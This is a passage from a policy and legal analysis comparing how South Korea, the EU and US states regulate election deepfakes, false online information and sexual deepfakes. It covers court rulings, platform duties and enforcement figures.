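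These first judgments will matter beyond the individual defendants because the meaning of "hard to distinguish from reality" has so far rested on the NEC's interpretation, which the casebook describes as a general standard that may not fit every case. A court could find that an ordinary voter would recognise as a joke something the commission had treated as a forgery. That would cast doubt on some of the 10,510 removals in 2025.

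### Satire, avatars and the constitutional challenge

On 1 October 2025 the digital rights group Open Net asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban. Its main objection is that the law punishes a technique instead of a harm. Open Net (2025) points out that Article 82-8 applies regardless of whether the content is true, the person shown agreed to it, or a label identifies it as AI. People who only share a video face the same penalties as its maker.

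The group gives examples of speech it considers valuable. A voter might reconstruct a real event that nobody filmed, or use parody to criticise a candidate's conduct. Someone who fears retaliation might campaign through an invented face. A candidate might show what a promised park would look like, or improve the weather in a campaign video. Satirists can still use drawings and obvious exaggeration, but the ban rules out parody that depends on looking real for the first few seconds, as much of the best video satire does.

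Open Net also argues that the older law was enough. Before the Assembly passed the ban, the NEC said it could act against deepfakes containing false claims under the existing false-information offence. If so, Article 82-8 mainly extends the law to deepfakes that contain no false claims, which have the strongest case for protection.

In February 2024, a false "confession" video of President Yoon spread widely. In the 46-second clip, Yoon appeared to denounce his own government as corrupt and incompetent. Its maker had rearranged footage of a real speech from the 2022 campaign. The original title called the confession imaginary, but copies soon circulated without that title. The police asked the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which reviews online content, to act, and on 23 February it decided to have the clip blocked.

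Article 82-8 did not fit the Yoon clip well, though many people called the clip a deepfake. The maker had apparently cut real footage together, and the NEC's later casebook excludes manual editing from the ban. Yoon was also not a candidate in the April election, so it was debatable whether the clip counted as campaigning. The authorities still had it blocked, which supports Open Net's claim that they already had strong powers. Critics saw the blocking of an openly fictional attack on the president as censorship. But the loss of the clip's title supports the other side, because it shows that a label does little to protect people who see a copy without it.

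The strongest argument for the ban is that it lets officials act quickly. Proving that a video is false takes time, which the victim may not have in the last days before a vote. Officials can act faster if they only have to establish that the material is AI-made, realistic and part of a campaign. Labels are a weak alternative because, as Clark and Lewandowsky found, a warning only partly undoes a deepfake's influence. Defenders can also point out that the ban is temporary and does not cover text, cartoons or real footage.

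The need for speed does not justify the whole ban, however. When a candidate openly campaigns with an avatar of herself, she can confirm within minutes that it is hers, and no victim needs quick protection. The ban may also stop a candidate who has lost her voice to illness from campaigning with a synthetic copy of it. The Assembly could allow deepfakes that show only people who have consented, if a visible label stays on screen throughout, and keep the ban for realistic scenes in which real people say or do things they never did. Some US states exempt labelled or satirical material from their election deepfake laws.

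Recent rulings give Open Net some reason for hope. The Constitutional Court held in 2022 and 2023 that in political expression "freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception", and that the Assembly must choose the mildest restriction that protects fair elections. The court applied this principle to election law in July 2022, when it struck down a broad ban on gatherings during election periods, which the Assembly replaced with one that mainly covers meetings of more than 25 people. In 2021 it also rejected a rule that made people verify their names before commenting on election news online.

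The deepfake ban is easier to defend than those rules, because a convincing forgery can mislead voters in a way that a meeting or an anonymous comment cannot. No ruling on the complaint is known so far. If the court agrees with only part of it, it can declare the article incompatible with the constitution and leave the Assembly to rewrite it, rather than strike down the whole article at once. It did this in 2019 with the rules on campaign loudspeakers, which the Assembly amended in January 2022 by adding noise limits.

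## Election deepfakes in EU and US law

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans realistic AI videos from election campaigns as Korea does. The EU relies mainly on duties for large online platforms and rules for paid political advertising, and leaves criminal law to its member states. In the US, 29 states have election deepfake laws in effect, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what those laws can forbid.

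### What EU law asks of platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, does not make election deepfakes illegal. It protects a platform from liability for a user's post until the platform learns that the post is illegal, and after that only if the platform removes it promptly. Whether a deepfake is illegal usually depends on national law. One that defames a candidate may well be illegal, but if it is merely false, the platform can often decide under its own terms of use whether to remove it.

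Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess how their services could harm elections, and must reduce the risks they find, for instance by marking realistic fakes prominently. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. These duties concern the platform's system as a whole, so a candidate cannot use them to force the removal of one video.

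In March 2024 the Commission published election guidelines for these platforms. They recommend dedicated election teams, cooperation with national authorities and fact-checkers, clear labels on deepfakes, and a plan for incidents such as a fake that spreads just before the vote. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that chooses other measures should be able to show that those measures work equally well.

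In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The Irish media regulator contacted Meta, Facebook's owner, and Meta removed the video, but it had already begun to spread. Connolly won the election comfortably.

### Political advertising and national offences

Since 10 October 2025, an EU regulation has required political ads to carry a label naming the sponsor and the election concerned, with further information on the money spent. Advertisers can use people's personal data to target them online only with their explicit consent. Sponsors from outside the EU cannot buy ads in the three months before a vote. In the final month, large publishers have 48 hours to deal with a complaint that an ad breaks the rules.

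The regulation does not require ads to be true. A sponsor could properly label a fake speech as a political ad and still run it, unless another law forbade the content. The regulation also does not cover personal opinions that nobody has paid to publish.

Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertising in the EU when the rules took effect, because they considered the rules too hard to apply. A campaign therefore cannot openly pay to spread a fake speech on Facebook or YouTube, but it can still post it for free. The withdrawal may also hurt candidates targeted by deepfakes, because their campaigns can no longer buy ads there to correct the fakes.

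Italy comes closest to a specific offence for election deepfakes. Its criminal code already punished people who use deception to prevent someone from exercising a political right, or to make them exercise it against their will. A law of September 2025 raised the penalty to between two and six years in prison if the deception involves AI. The law also made it a crime to harm people by spreading deceptive AI imitations of them without their consent. Prosecutors have more to prove under the first offence than under Korea's ban, because they must connect the deception to what a voter did.

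France offers a faster remedy, though a civil one. In the three months before a national election, a candidate can ask a judge to stop the deliberate, artificial and massive spread of false online claims that could distort the vote. The judge has 48 hours to decide. A single post that people share of their own accord would probably not qualify.

### Three state bans and 26 disclosure laws

In August 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 US states that had passed election deepfake laws, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws. Of the remaining 29 states, three ban election deepfakes and the others require disclosure.

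| State law | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban in Minnesota | 90 days before an election, with further periods tied to party conventions and absentee voting |
| Ban in Texas | 30 days before an election |
| Ban in Maryland | All year |
| Disclosure rules in 26 states | Most often 90 days before an election; in some states all year |

MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a summary by a firm that tracks legislation, also lists Oregon as having a ban. That appears to be a mistake, since Oregon officials are enforcing a disclosure rule. According to MultiState, Colorado's period starts 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. Colorado also requires metadata identifying the AI tool and the time of creation, which could help investigators if a platform preserves it.

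Most of these laws cover only material that a reasonable person would take for real, and many exempt satire, news organisations and platforms. Some states require proof that the person who shared a fake intended to deceive, while others require only that the person should have known it was fake.

This year Oregon first tested its 2024 law on disclosing AI in campaign ads. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes unlabelled AI videos by Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress. One showed the Democratic governor with glowing red eyes, tormenting children beside a statue of a winged goat. A candidate in another district complained on 15 May. The state was still investigating on 9 July, after Lockwood had lost the primary.

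A court could fine Lockwood up to $10,000, but he has a good defence because Oregon's law exempts satire and covers only depictions that a reasonable person would believe. The case suggests that a disclosure law may do little during a campaign, because even if the state wins, voters in that primary will have seen the videos without a label.

### Why a judge blocked California's laws

California passed two laws in 2024 that went further than most. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. AB 2839 targeted people who made and shared deceptive material, and let recipients sue them.

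Judge John Mendez struck down California's AB 2655 on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) explains that he found it in conflict with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech. The conflict with Section 230 is a serious obstacle for any state that wants a removal system like Korea's. More careful drafting of a state law would not solve the problem, but Congress could amend Section 230.

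AB 2839 failed on constitutional grounds later that month. US courts apply a test called strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive way to serve it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), accepted the first point. Deepfakes can mislead voters and damage trust, and the state had real examples. But the court found several faults in the law:

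- It covered false material that might harm a candidate but left flattering fakes alone, which amounts to favouring one viewpoint.
- It allowed people to sue without showing that the material had harmed them.
- California had not shown that milder measures would fail. The court suggested fact-checking, existing defamation law, or a narrower ban on lies about when and how to vote.
- It required satirists to add a disclaimer so large that it could fill the screen. In the court's words, "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke".
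- Its standard of "reasonably likely" harm to a candidate's prospects was too vague. At the hearing, the state's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered the video that had started the case.

The video was a parody advertisement by Christopher Kohls, who publishes as "Mr Reagan", and used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice. The objections about viewpoint and vagueness are persuasive, since an invented speech in favour of open borders could win a candidate some voters and lose her others. The court's confidence in milder measures is less convincing. A defamation suit will rarely end before the vote, and California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for the government to counter them. The plaintiffs' expert answered that crowdsourced notes and chatbots already correct falsehoods on a large scale, but a correction also has to reach the people who saw the fake.

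The order protects only the three plaintiffs from California's enforcement of AB 2839, though other people could rely on the same reasoning if they were sued. Neither ruling concerned AB 2355, a separate California law that, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, requires political committees to put a disclaimer on AI-generated ads.

Korea's ban would probably fail the same test. It covers deepfakes that help a candidate as well as those that harm one, so it avoids the objection that it discriminates by viewpoint. But it also covers labelled videos, true statements and avatars that candidates make of themselves, so an American court would ask why a label or a narrower offence would not be enough.

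### Hawaii's settlement and the open case in Minnesota

Hawaii lost a similar case, brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Judge Shanlyn Park ruled against the state on 30 January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Hawaii's law had banned recklessly distributing deceptive ads that might hurt a candidate or change how people vote. AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* says Park also accepted the state's interest in fair elections but found the law too broad, partly because it took too little account of satirists. Officials agreed to settle in May, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free-Speech Law in Hawaii*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

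Hawaii has since banned deepfakes in ads when the person shown has not consented, Axios reports. The consent requirement lets candidates use their own avatars, but it may still face objections over satire, because satirists rarely get consent from the politicians they mock.

Minnesota's ban remains in force. It is a crime there to share a deepfake to injure a candidate or influence an election if the person depicted did not consent and the sharer knows or should know that it is fake. A state or local candidate who breaks the law loses the nomination or office.

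Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video. On 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the court's main reasoning. Kohls had labelled his video as a parody, so a reasonable person would not think it was real, and the law therefore did not threaten him. Franson had shared Elon Musk's copy, which had no label, so the law arguably did apply to her. But she had waited 16 months to sue, which the court considered too long for someone seeking urgent relief.

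The court did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. Under its reasoning, a clear parody label can take a video outside the ban, which makes the law milder than it looks. The reasoning also puts the risk on people who share a copy after someone else has removed the label, and who may not know there was one.

The appeals court denied a rehearing, and the case is waiting for possible coordination with a challenge by Musk's company X, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page since updated by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Also according to the page, one of the state's experts, who argued that free speech could not counteract deepfakes, cited a nonexistent article generated by ChatGPT, and the trial judge threw out the whole declaration.

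X's challenge to Minnesota's election deepfake ban has made little progress either. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge dismissed the company's Section 230 claim in December 2025 because X had not shown that it distributes deepfakes in order to influence elections. X then amended its complaint. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss the new version as well, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution. If the state is right, the ban gives X little legal reason to remove deepfakes.

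### The Biden robocall and the federal agencies

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI-made imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's Democratic rivals, admitted arranging the calls.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting services, responded on 8 February by ruling that AI voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. It later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, and the telephone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary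 was not a real election because the national party had not recognised it, and a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

The commission could act because the fake came by phone. It has no similar power over a video on a social network. In 2024 it proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose the use of AI in political ads, but there is no known final rule.

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write new rules on deepfakes in September 2024. It said the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mainly covers candidates who pretend to speak for an opponent and people who raise money under false pretences, so it would not cover most deepfakes made by ordinary supporters. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, concludes that federal law does not yet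 regulate deepfake ads.

### One fake speech in Korea, Europe and the United States

Suppose a supporter of one candidate makes a realistic AI video in which the rival promises to halve old-age pensions. The supporter posts it on Facebook without a label, 30 days before the vote.

In South Korea the post is a crime, and the election commission can have Facebook delete it without delay. The supporter cannot defend the video as satire if voters could mistake it for a real speech.

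In the EU, the supporter may have broken no law. Article 50 of the AI Act would require a label only if the rival's opponent had published the video as part of a professional campaign. The rival can report the video to Meta, which must give a timely answer but has no fixed deadline. If Meta removes the video, it must give the supporter its reasons, and the supporter can appeal. The supporter might face prosecution under Italian law for harming the rival with a deceptive imitation. The treatment of satire depends on national law and the platform's terms, and under the AI Act a professional publisher needs only a discreet label for an obviously satirical work.

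US law on election deepfakes varies by state. In Minnesota, a person who shares one could face up to 90 days in jail for a first offence, and the candidate depicted could ask a court for an order against further distribution. Texas punishes a person who makes a fake video and has it published within 30 days of the vote, so the statute doesn't cover videos published earlier. In Oregon, the violation is failing to label the video. In a state with no deepfake law, the candidate could sue for defamation but would have to prove that the person who shared the video knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

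| | Korea | EU | Minnesota | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be liable | Anyone who makes or shares it to campaign | Depends on national law; a professional campaign must label it | Anyone who shares it with the required knowledge and intent | Whoever breaks the disclosure rule |
| Who can have it removed | Election commission | Platform, or national courts and authorities | Platform by choice; a court can order the sharer to stop | Platform by choice |
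| How fast | Without delay | No general deadline | No deadline for platforms | No deadline for platforms |
| Satire | Illegal if realistic | Generally allowed, subject to national law | Clearly labelled parody is allowed | Exempt |

Korea gives the rival by far the best chance of getting the speech removed before the vote, but it also gives officials the most power to remove jokes. Maryland might offer a middle way, since its law gives state election officials a defined role in responding to deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. But no state can easily force a platform to act under the current Section 230.

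### Little evidence that any of these rules work

No known study from the 2025 or 2026 elections measures whether a ban, a disclosure law or the EU's platform rules reduced the spread or effect of deepfakes. The available research mostly counts AI material or tests how people react to it.

The best American figures on disclosure come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (May 2026) identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, of which 48 per cent had an AI disclaimer. By September the group had found at least 164 such ads, with spending of just under $80 million. Only 31 per cent of them had a disclaimer, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). If the 164 include the first 33, about 35 of the 131 new ads (27 per cent) had a disclaimer.

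These figures do not prove that campaigns broke the law. Many of the ads may have run in states without a disclosure rule, or may have used AI for scenery that no state requires them to disclose. The true disclosure rate could also be lower, because the researchers found some ads by searching for disclaimers, which made unlabelled ads easier to miss. Still, the share of labelled ads fell while more than half the states had a disclosure law, so these laws have not made labels the norm nationwide. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) also reports growing use and non-disclosure.

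Campaigns have a reason to leave the label off. Kuckuk (2025), presenting research for the NCSL to Vermont legislators, said that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it, but also that the effects of labels are small and that it is unclear whether they work. A campaign that expects to lose votes by using a label may prefer to risk a fine, which would come after the election if it came at all.

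The final total for the midterms was much higher than the September total. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that it was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. This implies that only about $60,000 was spent in 2024, so some of the growth may come from better tracking.

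The ads do not seem to have won many votes. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports heavy Republican losses and notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. This is weak evidence about persuasion, since many other things affect an election and Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. It is even weaker evidence about the Texas ban, which applied only in the last 30 days.

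*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) gives a better idea of how far deepfakes spread. The study used detection software on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. About 6 per cent of the election-related images were deepfakes, but most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. The harmful ones accounted for 0.12 per cent of views on X, mainly because the accounts that posted most deepfakes had few followers. The study covered images rather than video, so it would have missed a fake speech. The paper expresses more concern about a single plausible fake at a tense moment than about the total number.

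A low average audience weakens the case for broad bans and for labels on every AI image, but not necessarily the case for a fast procedure for removing the rare convincing forgery. Testing such a procedure would require data, which platforms have, on how many people saw each fake before and after its removal. The Korean election commission counts its removal requests, but there is no known public count of the views they prevented.

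## False information and harmful deepfakes outside elections

The AI Basic Act regulates only suppliers of AI, so it usually places no duties on someone who posts a harmful deepfake outside an election campaign. Korea deals with the poster and the platform mainly through the Information and Communications Network Act (the Network Act), which covers online content in general, and the criminal law on sexual images.

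### What the Network Act now prohibits

The National Assembly amended the Network Act on 24 December 2025 by 170 votes to three, with four abstentions. Many opposition members boycotted the vote, according to DW's *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026). The amendment took effect on 7 July 2026, together with a revised enforcement decree.

BKL's *Korea Tightens Rules on False and Manipulated Information* (2025), a client note by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, sets out the definitions. False information is content that is wholly or partly untrue. Manipulated information is content that someone has altered so that others take it for fact. Spreading either online is unlawful only if all of these conditions are met:

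- The person knows that the content is false or manipulated.
- The person intends to harm others or to make an unjust profit.
- The post infringes someone's personal or property rights, or the public interest.

Satire and parody are exempt. The definitions do not mention AI, so a deepfake is treated like a doctored photograph or an invented quotation. The ban on campaign deepfakes, by contrast, can make a realistic AI video a crime even if everything in it is true.

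"Partly untrue" would cover a large share of what people write online, so the law is limited mainly by its conditions about knowledge and intent. These are also the hardest conditions to prove. A person who shares a convincing fake because they believe it does not meet the knowledge condition.

The amendment also changed the separate category of "illegal information", which now includes posts that incite violence or discrimination against people because of characteristics such as race, sex, disability or age. True statements that damage someone's reputation are no longer in the category, although they can still be criminal defamation. Lawmakers discussed limiting that crime to facts about private life but left it as it was.

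### Who can sue, and for how much

Anyone harmed by false, manipulated or illegal information can claim damages. The sum depends on who posted it and what they knew.

| Consequence | Who can face it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | Anyone | Intent or negligence; the court can set up to 50 million won (about $33,000) if the loss is hard to prove |
| Damages of up to five times the loss | Media outlets and larger commercial creators | They knew the content was unlawful, meant to cause harm or make an unjust profit, and infringed the victim's rights |
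| Surcharge of up to 1 billion won (about $660,000) | Commercial posters | They spread content at least twice after a final court judgment against it |
| Criminal fine of up to 70 million won | Anyone | Defamation with false facts; the old maximum was 50 million won |

The decree defines which creators face the fivefold damages. According to Shin & Kim, they must have posted at least three other items in the previous three months and earned money from advertising or similar sources. They must also have at least 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 views a month.

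Suppose a YouTuber with 150,000 subscribers knowingly posts a deepfake in which a bakery owner admits to using spoiled cream, and the bakery loses 20 million won. A court could award the owner up to 100 million won, five times the loss. A viewer with 300 followers who carelessly reposts the clip could owe ordinary damages, but not the fivefold amount.

The Korea Times reporter Jung (2026), in *[ANALYSIS] Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules*, writes that a viral video, a one-star review on a delivery app and a heated post in a parenting forum now fall under the same legal standard. That is true of the basic prohibition but not of fivefold damages, because a customer who writes restaurant reviews for free does not meet the test for them.

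The Act exempts material spread in the public interest from the higher damages. It also bars people from seeking these damages to obstruct legitimate criticism, and a defendant can ask the court for an early ruling on whether a claim is abusive. If the court dismisses a public figure's claim as abusive, it must publicise the dismissal. The decree's list of public figures includes election candidates, senior officials, party leaders, heads of media companies and the people who control large business groups.

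Ministers and company chairmen can still sue despite these safeguards. The safeguards help a newspaper end a weak case sooner, but it still needs a lawyer, and the case still takes months. A large newspaper can handle this more easily than a YouTuber who has just passed 100,000 subscribers.

### The duties of eight large platforms

The heavier duties apply to platforms where people exchange information, such as social networks, forums and video sites, if they have at least one million daily users. The government had expected to regulate 15 companies. BKL's *Partial Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Network Act* (2026) explains that it then excluded search engines and services that broker sales.

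On 8 July the media commission named eight platforms under the "fake news" law: Naver, Kakao, Nate and DC Inside from Korea, and Google, Meta, X and TikTok from abroad (Park Ji-won, 2026, *Google, Meta, TikTok named under 'fake news' law*). It gave them time to contest the designation (안, 2026, *네이버·카카오·구글·디시인사이드 등 8곳, 허위조작정보 대상*).

A user who reports a post must give a name, contact details, the post's web address, reasons and supporting material. The platform must confirm that it received the report. It can then delete or hide the post, cut off the poster's advertising income, suspend the account, or dismiss the report. It must explain any action to both sides and tell them how to appeal. The Act limits platforms' power to delete material by news organisations.

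BKL's account suggests that a platform must handle a report about a post but can decide to leave the post up, though some news coverage describes removal as compulsory. The decree's new schedule of fines supports BKL's account. It sets fines of 3 million to 10 million won for failing to file a report with the media commission and for refusing to hand over user information for mediation, but none for a wrong decision about a post.

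Platforms must also write their own policies on false information and publish figures on reports and removals every six months. On the day the amendment took effect, Naver introduced a six-month period for appeals and Daum added false information to its list of prohibited acts, according to Lee So-hyun's *False and Manipulated Information Act Takes Effect* (2026). None of these rules requires platforms to keep the AI labels that suppliers must add under Article 31 of the AI Basic Act.

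Korea puts more of the financial pressure on the person who posts than the EU does. The EU's Digital Services Act does not prohibit false information as such, and its fines apply to platforms.

### Three findings in the first 34 reviews

Korean platforms can refer difficult posts to the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body whose members include Naver, Kakao and Daum. A special KISO committee decides whether a post meets the legal definition.

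None of the first 23 posts that KISO reviewed qualified as false or manipulated information, 변 (2026) reported on 2 September in *허위·조작 KISO 첫 심의 23건 모두 '해당없음'…3가지 요건 충족 안돼*. KISO explained that a false post qualifies only if it also has the required purpose and causes a specific harm to rights or the public interest.

On 22 September the committee reviewed another 11 posts and found that three were unlawful. 변 (2026), in *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다…입법조사처는 "규제 재정비 필요"*, describes them:

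- An advertisement for earthen beds claimed that Korea had the world's highest tuberculosis rate and that heated concrete floors were the cause.
- A building firm presented photographs of another company's work as its own.
- A post used an AI-made newspaper page to distort the history of the May 18 movement, the 1980 pro-democracy uprising in Gwangju.

KISO asked its members to delete and block all three. As far as the descriptions show, only the newspaper page involved AI. It also tests the law most, because it harms the public interest and may have no individual victim. A platform can remove such a page, but probably nobody can claim fivefold damages for it unless it also attacks an identifiable person.

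After more than 100 days, people were still confused about the scope of the higher damages, according to 백 (2026), in *[7·7법 점검] ① '알쏠달쏭 허위조작정보' 인정된 사례 보니*. No court is known to have awarded fivefold damages so far, which is unsurprising because a contested civil case rarely ends within five months.

As the law took effect, a civic group announced that it would file a complaint against Lee Sung-yoon, a lawmaker in the ruling Democratic Party, which had passed the law, over a post criticising former Prime Minister Kim Min-seok. The Segye Ilbo's *[사설] 고소·고발 혼란상 예고한 정통망법… 보완 입법 시급* (2026), an editorial, described this as the start of a wave of indiscriminate complaints. BKL mentions no new crime of spreading false information, only a higher fine for defamation, so a criminal complaint would probably have to prove defamation.

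### Press freedom and foreign platforms

The Journalists Association of Korea warned that repeated large claims could have an "unavoidable chilling effect" on the media (Kim, 2026, *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect*). The Seoul Foreign Correspondents' Club was also concerned. Kim Hong-yeol, a professor at Duksung Women's University, expects platforms to delete lawful posts to avoid trouble.

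The media commission replied that private platforms, not officials, decide how to handle reported posts, and that reporting in the public interest is exempt from the damages. It also stressed that the courts ultimately decide what is false. One of its members, Ryu Shin-hwan, added that the law does not apply to private conversations and does not make platforms share the poster's liability, according to Lee So-hyun's *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship* (2026).

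This answers the charge of direct state censorship better than it answers the journalists' complaint. A reporter who drops a story about a powerful company for fear of a lawsuit never gets to invoke the public-interest exemption. KISO has said that the feared chilling effect has not appeared in its cases, but its cases could hardly show it, because the committee sees only published posts that a platform was unsure about. The platforms' first six-monthly reports will be more informative, especially if they show how many posts were restored after an appeal.

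The US government also objected. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, wrote that it was "better to give victims civil remedies than give regulators invasive license" for censorship. But the fivefold damages are a civil remedy, and the regulator's largest penalty, the 1 billion won surcharge, applies only after a final court judgment. Her criticism better fits the media commission's power to supervise how platforms handle reports, because an official can pressure a company without issuing an order.

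CCIA (2025), the US technology trade group, argued in October 2025 that under the bill the government could use regulatory threats to have politically inconvenient content suppressed, "deputizing private firms to enforce state censorship". Warnings about trade friction with the United States also came up during the Assembly's deliberations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amended ICT Network Act Infringes on Freedom of Expression*.

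Korean companies have the opposite complaint. They follow KISO's decisions, while YouTube judges posts under its own policies, and 변 reports concern that this puts domestic platforms at a disadvantage. YouTube told the Associated Press that it would keep talking to those involved, but did not say what it would change. If Google largely carries on as before, the law will have the least effect on YouTube, where more than half of South Koreans got their news, according to a 2023 survey cited by Seungmin Helen Lee.

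The opposition lawmaker Joo Jin-woo said in July that he would challenge the law in the Constitutional Court, according to 유 (2026), *7일 정보통신망법 시행…주진우 "입틀막" vs 민주 "국민 보호"*. It is unclear whether he has done so. Days before the law took effect, he noted that no body yet existed to judge what was false, which is a fair point about haste.

### Labels for AI-made advertisements

On 10 December 2025 the government announced a plan to curb advertisements in which AI-generated experts, such as doctors, or deepfaked celebrities recommend food and medicines. Anyone who makes, edits and posts AI-generated pictures or video would have to label them, and other users would not be allowed to remove the label. Platforms would have to make sure that advertisers complied. The government intended to add the labelling requirement to the Network Act and bring it into force in early 2026.

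The plan would close part of the gap in the AI Basic Act, under which a company that advertises with an AI-made doctor is normally only a user. The duty's current status is uncertain, since neither BKL's summary of the December amendment nor Shin & Kim's summary of the July decree lists it. In November 2026 Park Ji-yeon called for a separate law on preserving labels, which suggests that at least the platform part was not yet in force.

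The government also wanted to remove false advertisements faster. The content review body would examine those for food, medicines and similar products within 24 hours of a request, and an emergency procedure would let officials have the most harmful ones blocked before the review ended. An advertisement that nobody reports could still run for weeks, because the 24 hours would start only with a request. A seller can also upload the same fake-doctor advertisement again under a new account.

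The food and drug ministry found more than 96,700 illegal online advertisements for food and medical products in 2024 and 68,950 in the first nine months of 2025. The daily average fell from about 264 to about 253, so the number was not rising when the government announced the plan. The figures cover all illegal advertisements and do not separate out those that used AI.

A dishonest seller of diet pills is unlikely to label the doctor in an ad as AI-made. The labeling duty could still help, because an official would only need to show that the doctor is artificial and the label is missing, without first disproving the medical claim. The duty is less useful for honest ads. For example, a label on an AI-made mountain behind a bottle of water gives buyers no useful information about the water.

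### Sexual deepfakes and the 2024 Telegram scandal

In August 2024, Korean media exposed networks of chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram where people swapped AI-made sexual images of women and girls they knew. Many rooms were organised by school or university. Members supplied ordinary photographs from social media, often with the victim's name, and others turned them into sexual images. Lee writes that most victims were underage.

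Korean law already punished people who made sexual deepfakes, but prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute them. People who made deepfakes and kept them private could escape punishment, as could people who only watched them. The Assembly closed both gaps on 26 September 2024 by amending the special law on sexual crimes, and the changes took effect on 16 October.

- Making or distributing a sexual deepfake without the person's consent now carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, whether or not the maker intended to share it.
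- Possessing, buying, storing or viewing one carries up to three years or a fine of up to 30 million won.
- Distributing one online for profit carries at least three years.

Lee gives the older position on making such images, with a maximum of five years and a requirement of intent to distribute.

A committee had limited the viewing offence to people who "knowingly" possess or watch a deepfake, but the full Assembly removed the word because it feared suspects would claim ignorance. Prosecutors must still prove intent under the general rules of criminal law, so someone who opens a link without knowing what it contains should not be guilty. Guilt is harder to decide when people stay in a chat room after seeing what its members post.

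To get into closed chat rooms, police have also been able to investigate online sex crimes undercover, since September 2021 when the victims are minors and since 4 June 2025 when they are adults. With a superior's approval, officers can hide that they are police. They normally need a court's permission to use a false identity with forged documents.

A case at Seoul National University showed the need for this. Two graduates and others made and spread sexual deepfakes of dozens of women, and police had closed earlier complaints without identifying the main offender. Won Eun-ji, a journalist with the group Team Flame, posed as a man in the chat rooms for about two years and helped police catch the main offender.

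### More cases, and mostly teenage suspects

Police recorded 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, nearly seven times as many. They recorded 1,553 in the 12 months to October 2025. The last two figures both include November and December 2024, so they can't be added together.

Part of the increase is probably real, because the tools became free and easy to use. But many victims first came forward after the scandal, some to report older images, and from October 2024 police could also count people who had only watched deepfakes. The figures are better evidence that the problem had been badly under-reported than of how fast it grew.

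Police caught 682 suspects in 2024, and 548 (80 per cent) were teenagers. Of these, 104 were aged 10 to 13, too young for criminal punishment in Korea, although a family court can order measures such as supervision. In the year to October 2025, the share of teenagers fell to about 62 per cent. Undercover work and the viewing offence may have led police to catch more adults.

A maximum sentence of seven years does little to deter a 13-year-old, who cannot go to prison and probably does not know the law. Among children this age, schools and app makers may prevent more harm than another increase in sentences would. The ban on possession is more useful against adults who run or pay for chat rooms, because police who seize a phone no longer have to prove what the owner planned to do with the images.

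### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and EU rules

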